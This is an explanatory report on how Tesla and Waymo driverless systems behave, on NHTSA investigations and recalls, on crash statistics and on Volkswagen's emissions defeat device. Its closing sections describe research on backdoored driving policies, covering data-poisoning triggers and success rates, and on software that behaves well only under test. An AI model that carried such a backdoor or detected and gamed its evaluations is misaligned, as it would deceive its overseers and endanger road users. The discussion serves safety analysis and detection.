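Later reports give different totals because they count different things. Ott wrote in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints, up from 58 incidents. The 62 includes only vehicle owners' complaints, whereas the 58 also included media reports and crash reports Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's rule requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla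 dated 3 December, allows a like-for-like comparison.

| Source of report | October 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner complaints | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports from Tesla | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

The total rose by 22 in two months. Publicity about the investigation may have encouraged some owners to complain, so the rise does not show that the software got worse.

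Most of the reports describe cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes or using the wrong lane at a junction. In six of the crash reports, a car entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured someone. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The reported incidents look more like mistakes than rule-bending, because few human drivers knowingly turn into oncoming traffic to save time.

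The investigation may reveal little about Mad Max. The December letter does not list speeding among the alleged violations. NHTSA asks Tesla for 33 details about each incident, including the map version, but not the speed profile. The agency did leave open the possibility of considering other kinds of violation if evidence emerged.

Tesla was slow to answer NHTSA's questions. In January 2026 it said that 8,313 records still needed manual review, and the agency gave it five more weeks to answer some of the questions (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its accounts of individual crashes. The agency has since published no decision to close or upgrade the case, so PE25012 appears to remain a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation.

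The Tesla investigation reported as "upgraded" in 2026 is a separate case about how well the cameras work in poor visibility, and has no direct bearing on how assertively the software drives. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or similar conditions may have impaired the cameras. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, on 18 March 2026.

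### Is the supervising driver responsible?

Tesla defends a fast profile on the grounds that the driver is in control. An adult chooses Mad Max, can see the speed on the screen and can cancel the software by touching the brake. This argument is stronger for speeding than for running a red light, because speeding usually lasts long enough for an attentive person to notice and correct it.

Colorado police applied the same reasoning when they stopped a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver blamed the software, but the officers held the driver responsible, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

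However, drivers have had less precise control over speed since the profiles replaced the adjustable margin over the limit. In July 2026 a driver who had received a speeding ticket argued in Electrek (2026) that if Tesla wanted drivers to be accountable for their speed, it should give them back the tool to set it. Teslarati reported that Elluswamy rejected the idea in August, calling a maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and saying Tesla was instead working on learning users' implied preferences. A car that infers how fast its owner likes to go could speed even if the owner had never selected a fast profile.

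The old control still exists in some places. On an owners' forum, a user called browncowboy described a way to set a cap of 50 mph or more, which doesn't help on a 35 mph street. Tesla's manual for the Dutch market still includes a speed offset, so the company evidently can provide one.

In Zipper's article, Phil Koopman objects more broadly that a company decides its product will break the law and the driver suffers the consequences. Some customers like a fast profile, and they pay the fines, so Tesla has little reason to hold back. Courts may change that. In August 2025 a Florida jury rejected Tesla's attempt to blame drivers alone and awarded $243 million to the family of a person killed by a car using Autopilot. Tesla was appealing the verdict at the end of that year.

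Supervision also works less well in practice than the argument requires. *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, a Turkish news report of September 2026, describes a US congressman's letter about 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. NHTSA told Tesla that one function might encourage drowsy drivers to switch the software on. As part of PE25012, the agency is examining whether some manoeuvres happen too suddenly for even an attentive driver to stop them.

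The argument that the driver is responsible did not prevent the removal of rolling stops in 2022, when the driver was just as responsible in law. The difference may be that Tesla had stated in writing that the car would go through a stop sign without stopping, whereas it describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds" and does not specify whether they are above the limit.

### Speed and crash risk

Another defence of speeding is that a car should match the traffic around it. If everyone else is doing 70 mph in a 60 mph zone, a car at 60 mph forces others to brake or overtake. The classic support for this view is a US government study, David Solomon's *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle* (1964). Solomon compared the speeds of cars in crashes with those of ordinary traffic and found a U-shaped curve, in which drivers near the average speed crashed least and slower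 and faster drivers crashed more.

The evidence for the slow side of Solomon's curve is weaker. Solomon took his speed estimates from crash reports, and many of the slow cars were slowing to turn, which is dangerous for other reasons. When later researchers excluded turning vehicles, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared.

Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide used a better method in *Travelling Speed and the Risk of Crash Involvement* (1997). They reconstructed the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes in 60 km/h zones and compared them with those of 604 cars passing the same places under similar conditions. The risk of an injury crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and they found no significant increase in risk for slower cars. The exact figure does not apply to motorways, which differ from city streets, but the study gives little support to the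 idea that keeping to the limit is dangerous.

Even if matching traffic is safer, that supports using Standard, the profile that Tesla says follows the flow. Tesla describes Hurry as faster than Standard, and Mad Max as faster still. A car doing 82 mph among cars doing 65 mph closes on each of them at 17 mph and has to keep changing lanes to get past. Solomon's curve also shows a higher crash risk for cars going much faster than the traffic around them.

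Software reacts faster than the human drivers in these studies, but that helps less than it might seem. A human driver at 45 mph who takes one second to react to an obstacle and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 45 m. Over the same distance, a car that started at 64 mph, the speed in the Colorado case, would slow only to about 21 mph even if its software braked with no delay, and to about 52 mph with the same one-second delay. The faster car also carries about twice the energy, since energy rises with the square of speed and (64/45)² ≈ 2.

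The effect could extend beyond the cars that use the profile. In the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's power model, a widely used rule of thumb, fatal crashes on a road rise with roughly the fourth power of average traffic speed. If enough fast cars raised that average by 3%, the model would predict about 13% more fatal crashes (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13).

No public data show the crash rate of Mad Max or whether it is more dangerous than Tesla's other profiles. A useful comparison would need the miles driven and the crashes in each profile, on similar roads. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators complained that NHTSA does not require companies to report miles driven and that Tesla regularly redacts details of its crashes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more fatal US crashes in which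 Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reported as engaged. The redactions also limit what anyone can learn from these crashes.

Tesla's overall safety statistics can't make up for the missing data. The senators point out that the company compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a broader federal category of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of data on the software, acknowledges that drivers choose where and when to use it, which can distort a comparison with manual driving. A comparison between profiles would have the same problem, because people probably choose Mad Max when they are in a hurry, and often on fast roads. A raw crash rate would mix the effect of the profile with the effect of those trips.

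### Robotaxis in school zones

Arguments that rely on a supervising driver do not apply to Tesla's robotaxis. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who notices that a Cybercab is speeding therefore cannot slow it with a brake pedal.

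Later that month NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened the petition for review on 9 October as DP26010 (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition covers an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys operating with the automated driving system engaged.

The evidence so far is limited. NHTSA counts four reports and no crashes. Three are social media videos that came with the petition, and the fourth may be the petition itself, which the agency filed under a complaint number. Three clips cannot show how often the cars speed near schools, or whether the cause is a missed sign, an outdated map or a policy that tolerates speeding. The cause matters because such a policy would be Tesla's choice rather than a fault, like a missed sign, that the company would presumably want to fix.

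The allegation is still serious because school zones have lower limits to protect children who may step into the road, and the case for matching faster traffic is weakest there. If the cars do speed, Tesla cannot blame a customer for picking the profile or failing to brake. Under Texas's 2025 law, the citation would go to the company that holds the permit.

A petition is only a request for an investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receipt to grant or deny it, so the deadline is about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could lead to a recall.

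## Waymo's move to more assertive driving

Waymo's passengers do not choose a driving profile, so if the company makes its cars yield less, the change affects everyone who rides in them or shares the road with them. People in San Francisco noticed such a change in 2025, and Waymo confirmed that it had deliberately made its cars more assertive. That autumn a software release also made some Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses, which led to a recall in December 2025 and a new federal inquiry in November 2026. Waymo's published crash rates stayed far below those of human drivers throughout.

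### What people in San Francisco noticed

Waymo's cars once had a reputation for being too polite. Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said in an NPR interview (WUKY, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first. The cars could also wait for minutes behind a badly parked vehicle or hesitate too long when merging, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025).

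*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes people who found the newer driving style quite different. In September a driver followed two Waymos as they zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. A pedestrian said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front end. A passenger who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in the cars since May 2024 said they now passed closer to other vehicles than a human driver would. At a four-way stop, one Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later it changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped another for an illegal U-turn.

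Most of this is assertive driving. The unsignalled lane change and the U-turn broke traffic rules, but they may have been errors rather than intended behavior. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that rolled through a stop sign. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to stop fully. If that is true, Waymo differs from Tesla, whose engineers programmed its cars to make rolling stops.

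None of these few anecdotes includes a measurement of how much smaller the gaps had become, and they probably do not describe a single update. Earlier in 2025, William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Waymo said then that some assertiveness helped its cars blend in and made them more predictable.

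The best evidence that Waymo's driving style changed comes from the company. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said passive cars become disruptive, and that the change was "really necessary" to expand the service in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy.

Ludwick also described a rule that the cars now bend. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. A human stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would usually cross the line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Waymo regards this as a choice between conflicting rules and denies setting out to make its cars break the law.

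### Traffic, customers and rivals

Three kinds of pressure could push a robotaxi company towards assertive driving. Other road users want its cars out of the way, passengers want to arrive sooner, and competitors may take its business if it grows slowly. Going round a double-parked van can relieve all three, because it clears the lane and shortens the trip. The cars' behaviour alone therefore can't show which pressure mattered most.

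There is good evidence that pressure from traffic led Waymo to make its cars more assertive. Ludwick gave it as the reason, and electrive reports that other road users had complained about stuck cars. Waymo had also built features to keep its cars from holding up public buses, whose passengers are not its customers. The problem continued in 2025. During power failures in San Francisco on 20 December, Waymo cars reportedly stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions, and California regulators asked the company how this had affected police and fire services.

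Passengers had complained too. The frequent rider in Bindley's article avoided taking a Waymo downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a car whose owner was unloading furniture. Once the cars became more agile, she took them there without hesitation. She is only one customer, but her example shows how more assertive driving can gain Waymo trips it would otherwise lose.

There is much less evidence that rivals influenced the change. Ludwick mentioned the need to scale up but no competitor. Waymo's plan to quintuple its fleet by the end of 2027 suggests that it is in a hurry. Competition is a plausible reason, but a company with no rivals would also want more paying passengers. The case supports the idea that commercial growth favours assertive driving, but it does not show a race in which companies copy each other's risks.

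### Why the cars moved off past stopped school buses

A US school bus that is picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down for these buses, but some then set off again too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. If the software classifies the car as blocking one of these vehicles, it can move the car out of the way. This is sensible when, for example, a Waymo is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out of a stop.

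To determine whether a car is in another vehicle's way, Waymo's software has to predict where that vehicle is about to go. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software made these predictions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly classified it as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle nearby. The software then prioritized clearing the way over waiting, and the car drove past the bus while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

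According to Waymo, the features that keep priority vehicles moving were present before August and had not caused this behaviour. The new prediction method presumably worked better in other situations, or Waymo would not have released it. But it changed when those features took effect, so the cars passed school buses without anyone having to decide that they should. A feature meant as a courtesy to buses therefore put the children getting off them at risk.

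Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, the same month the driver in the tunnel saw the two cars zigzagging. The recall filing does not connect the defect to the company's effort to make its cars more assertive, so the timing may be a coincidence. However, both the release and that effort were meant to stop Waymo's cars from holding up other vehicles. Cars that always waited would have passed fewer school buses, but they would also have annoyed more bus drivers.

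### From the first incident to the recall

The first incident Waymo attributes to the defect was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus's arm had retracted. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports. A video from Atlanta had shown a Waymo driving around a stopped bus as children got off.

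Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. It stops the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo finished repairing the faulty software about two months after its wide release, and the cars kept running during school hours in the meantime. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running them while children travelled to and from school. Its letter listed 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved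 cars still waiting for the fix. In one of the incidents, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause service at those times and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but not the pause, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It said it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

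The 10 December filing covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. It lists 12 traffic citations linked to the defect, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The recall required nothing further from Waymo, which owns every affected car and so had no customers to notify. Its main practical effect was to put Waymo's explanation on the public record, where NHTSA could later compare it with what the cars did.

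### Violations after the fix

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's count of illegal passes by Waymo cars had risen from 19 to 24 by January 2026, even though Waymo had tested its software on the district's buses in December. A slightly later article, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), put Austin's count at 23 and Atlanta's at nine since May 2025. News reports from November 2026 still give 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta, which seem to be older totals.

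Atlanta's starting date suggests that the recalled defect was not the only cause of the violations. If any of the city's nine violations happened between May and August 2025, the faulty release cannot have caused them. Waymo also said its engineers were investigating an increase in such events, which implies that there had been some before.

An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading children. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the software, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant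 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

In this case the software had stopped and asked for help, and a human gave it the wrong answer. The safeguard made things worse, because without that answer the car would presumably have kept waiting. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers commit this offence before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures.

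On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether a recall remedy had worked. According to the agency's summary, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. If it finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

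The fix may have worked even if most of the school bus incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, while the period after that date includes most of a school year. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 24 school weeks, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.6. The real numbers are unavailable because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

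Waymo responded that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for much of the summer and a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority willing to issue it. Blad quotes a January statement from Waymo's chief safety officer that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The company could settle much of the argument by publishing how many of those encounters involve a stopped bus with its signals on, and how many times a car passed one.

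### How Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo's own researchers count every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault, in the crash reports that the company must send to NHTSA. This gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. For the human figure, they divide police-reported injury crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, by the miles that people drove there. They give more weight to dense areas, where crashes are more common, because Waymo does more of its driving there. They also raise the human figure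 to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. The result is 3.77 per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate about 82% lower.

The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for little of the reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The reduction is also 82% for crashes that set off an airbag, which the researchers don't adjust for underreporting. The method was peer-reviewed in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

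*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers read written accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which ruled out incidents such as a scratched sensor. Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The last figure is some evidence against the worry that hesitant robotaxis cause rear-end crashes, at least before Waymo's driving became more assertive.

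In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). Part of the gap comes from counting different kinds of crash. Another part probably comes from the choice of human drivers, since Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the densest parts of the city and the IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but the reported reduction depends a lot on the comparison group.

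Both studies compare Waymo with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that an attentive, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo used such a standard after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

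Waymo's comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph. Under steady braking, the drop in the square of a car's speed depends only on how hard it brakes and over what distance. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a drop of at least 253 (17² − 6²), and stopping from 15 mph takes a drop of only 225 (15²). A car that approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard over the same distance would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The Waymo car's quick reactions reduced the harm, but a more cautious approach might have prevented the collision. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including their speed.

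### Why the average can hide a growing problem

The 82% figure is compatible with the school-bus violations because it is based on injuries, and Waymo says none of the incidents in the recall involved a collision. Passing a stopped school bus is usually harmless because no child is stepping out at that moment, but the law forbids it because it can kill a child on the rare occasions when one is.

Even if some of these incidents hurt someone, the average would barely change. If passing a stopped bus injured a child once in 1,000 times, a hundred such passes would add 0.1 expected injury crashes to the 183 that Waymo had through June 2026, and the reduction would still round to 82%. A fleet could become much more dangerous around school buses and still be much safer than human drivers overall, as long as it kept avoiding the far more common crashes at junctions.

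The figure is also cumulative, so recent driving has limited influence on it. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If their injury crash rate had doubled in June alone, there would have been about 11 more crashes, and the reduction since 2020 would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

### Crash rates before and after the change

No published study compares Waymo's crash rates before and after it made its cars more assertive. The IIHS data end in December 2024, before the reported change. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, saying that dividing them would make the statistics less reliable. It has not published a date for the change.

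A rough comparison is still possible because an earlier edition of Waymo's data stops at December 2025. The published rates and mileages are precise enough to recover the number of crashes in each city. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives the rates per million miles for the first half of 2026.

| City | Injury crashes, to Dec 2025 | Injury crashes, Jan–June 2026 | Airbag crashes, to Dec 2025 | Airbag crashes, Jan–June 2026 |
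|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Injury crashes became less frequent in every city, while airbag crashes became slightly more frequent overall. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance, because the 2026 columns include only 54 injury crashes and 30 airbag crashes. San Francisco, where people noticed the new driving style, had only 14 injury crashes in those six months.

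Much of the drop in San Francisco was also due to where the cars were driving. The city's human benchmark fell too, from 7.47 to an implied 5.3 for the new miles, probably because Waymo had spread to quieter parts of the Bay Area. Compared with human drivers on the same streets, Waymo's cars barely improved, going from about 90% fewer injury crashes to about 91% fewer.

The earlier period is a poor baseline because it includes the months of 2025 when the cars were already becoming more assertive. Injury crashes could have risen during 2025 and then levelled off without this comparison showing it. But a surge after the new style was established is unlikely, because the four cities had only 54 injury crashes in the first half of 2026. They would have had about 66 at the earlier rate and more than 130 if that rate had doubled.

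Six months of driving is therefore enough to detect a large change in the fleet's injury rate, and Waymo could publish separate figures for each half-year without losing much reliability. Smaller changes, such as a 10% increase in injury crashes, would take years to detect at the 2026 mileage. To see the effect of a new driving style sooner, regulators would need counts of events far more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking, close passes and traffic violations, all of which Waymo's cars have the sensors to record.

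## Software that behaves well only when tested: Volkswagen and hidden triggers

Measurements of how a car drives are useful only if it drives the same way when nobody is measuring. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, ran the pollution controls properly during the test, and cut them back on the road. No carmaker is known to have done the same with driving behaviour. A learned driving policy could also contain a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears. Researchers have built backdoored policies in simulators and on recorded data, but there appears to be no public report of one in a production car.

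### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified Volkswagen that its 2.0-litre diesel cars broke the Clean Air Act. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. A second notice in November covered 3.0-litre engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The EPA counts about 590,000 cars with the software, while Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department gives about 585,000.

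The software was a defeat device, which makes a vehicle meet a requirement in tests but not in ordinary use. US law lets manufacturers vary a car's emission controls with conditions such as temperature or speed, but they must disclose each such function and justify it, for example as protection against engine damage. Volkswagen did not disclose the defeat device in its applications for certification.

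Regulators tested the cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place. Each car followed a published drive cycle, a fixed sequence of speeds that made results comparable between models but also made the test easy to recognise. If the car's speed matched this sequence, the software kept emissions within the limit. Otherwise the car ran in a road mode with much weaker emissions controls.

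The 3.0-litre cars injected less AdBlue on the road than in the test. AdBlue is a solution of urea and water that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using less of it allowed for a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let owners drive further between services.

Volkswagen regarded diesel sales in the United States as an important strategic goal. According to the plea agreement, supervisors realised that they could not design an engine that both met the stricter limits due in 2007 and attracted enough buyers. Some engineers objected to the defeat device in the autumn of 2006. At a meeting, a supervisor decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

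By 2012 parts were failing in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that the software was misidentifying ordinary driving as a test, and that the exhaust system could not withstand long use in the cleaner test mode. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added a check on the steering wheel, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version during maintenance on cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement, although it made the cheating more reliable.

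### Eighteen months from measurement to admission

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the study, and Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. Two of the three cars tested had the defeat device, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Measuring the exhaust away from a dynamometer was enough to reveal this, so the researchers did not need to read any code or know that a defeat device existed.

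The measurements did not show why the emissions were so high. When the California Air Resources Board asked, Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and it offered repairs that kept the device secret. The Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* describes a spring 2014 email in which an employee warned that some presenters suspected the cars of detecting the dynamometer. Suspicion alone was not enough for regulators to act on, and in March 2015 California approved new 3.0-litre models one day after Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi gave a presentation that concealed the device in them.

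Regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that the cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer. The company admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, about 18 months after it learned of the road measurements.

Volkswagen reached a $15 billion civil settlement with US authorities and car owners, according to Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017). It also pleaded guilty to three felonies, with a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and agreed to pay another $1.5 billion in civil penalties. These sums total about $33,000 per car. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening for defeat devices.

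### Could a self-driving car recognise a driving test?

Recognising a driving test would be technically easier than recognising an emissions test. Volkswagen's software had to infer the test from the car's speed and steering. A self-driving car tracks its position on a map, and could use its cameras to distinguish a test track from a street, or a dummy from a pedestrian.

A driving policy could even come to perform better in tests than on the road without anyone intending it. If developers keep tuning it on a standard set of test scenarios, it may learn those particular scenarios and do worse on similar ones. A regulator would then find a gap between test and road behaviour, as in the Volkswagen case, but no code written to cause it.

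A defeat device is useful only where there is a test to pass. US manufacturers face no federal driving test, so they have little to gain from software that recognises one. They would have more to gain under the United Nations rules of 2026, which include approval tests, but those rules also require monitoring of cars in use.

The commercial motive for making a robotaxi aggressive is similar to Volkswagen's. Volkswagen's customers got a bigger boot while other people breathed the exhaust. The robotaxi's passenger arrives sooner, while cyclists and other drivers bear much of the risk.

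Bad driving would be harder to hide than bad emissions. Measuring nitrogen oxides takes instruments, but anyone at a junction can see a car run a stop sign. Videos of Waymo's cars passing school buses reached regulators quickly. Smaller changes, such as a slightly shorter following time on the road than on a test track, would be detectable only by taking many measurements.

It would also be harder to prove why a car drove badly. The EPA could compare a car's exhaust with a fixed limit, but no two traffic situations are exactly the same. Suppose a car gives way to a dummy pedestrian in 198 of 200 track tests (99%), and to real pedestrians in 180 of 200 similar encounters on the road (90%). That difference is too large to be chance, but the manufacturer could still argue, perhaps correctly, that the car gave way less often on the road because real pedestrians, unlike dummies, hesitate.

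An investigator with access to the software could test this explanation by running the driving policy twice on the same recorded scene, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as whether the map places the car at a test centre or on an ordinary street. If the car brakes in one version and not in the other, the pedestrian's behaviour cannot explain the difference. This method works only if the investigator guesses which detail the software responds to, and manufacturers rarely let outsiders run their policies.

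Company documents can also show intent. According to the indictment, the head of Volkswagen's engine development responded to a slide about the defeat device by writing, "we shall please never present this anywhere". A manufacturer that made its cars drive worse outside tests might leave less obvious evidence. Engineers routinely adjust the penalties for delay and collisions, so a note that someone had lowered one would not show whether they meant to deceive.

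### How a backdoor gets into a driving policy

A backdoor differs from Volkswagen's defeat device in that the manufacturer may not know it is there. Learned driving policies get their behaviour from examples, which an attacker can alter. In data poisoning, the attacker changes a small share of the training data so that the model associates a trigger with an unwanted action, while the rest of the data still teaches it to drive normally. An attacker could also tamper with a finished model that a developer might then download and build on.

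People outside a carmaker's own staff can also have access to training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, assume an attacker at an outside company that labels driving data, and note that well-known driving datasets have used such companies.

Engineers could find the function that recognised the test by reading Volkswagen's code, but they could not find a backdoor this way, because training spreads its effect over the model's numerical weights. Digital signatures guard against false updates sent through a carmaker's servers, but they do not stop a backdoor introduced through poisoned training data, because the manufacturer itself would sign the resulting policy.

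### An early experiment with a traffic controller

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) put a backdoor into a learned controller for a single automated car. In their simulator, 21 vehicles drove round a 230-metre ring, and the controller learned to smooth out the waves of braking that human drivers tend to produce. The trigger was a combination of speeds and distances that the driver of the car in front could partly control.

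The backdoored controller did its normal job almost as well as a clean one, with an average score of 468.2 compared with 469.2. When the trigger appeared, it sped up and hit the vehicle ahead in all 20 simulated runs. The clean controller braked in the same situation. The researchers called this an insurance attack, because the driver behind usually gets the blame for a rear-end collision. Traffic in the simulation moved at only about 4 m/s (14 km/h), so such a crash would be more useful for fraud than for killing someone. A different backdoor made the automated car recreate the congestion it had learned to remove.

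### Backdoors in newer driving models

Chen and colleagues tested policies that also steered, on simulated roads that included junctions and roundabouts. They poisoned 10% of the training data. The trigger was a pattern of movement by other cars, and when it appeared, the policy suddenly turned left. The table gives the share of trips on which the car failed to reach its destination, with ranges across three triggers.

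| Difficulty of the map | Clean policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 90–100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15–34% | 73–100% |
| Hard | 18% | 21–33% | 56–100% |

Even without a trigger, all three backdoored policies failed more often than the clean one on the hard maps. A developer who had only the poisoned data might not notice, because they would have no clean policy for comparison.

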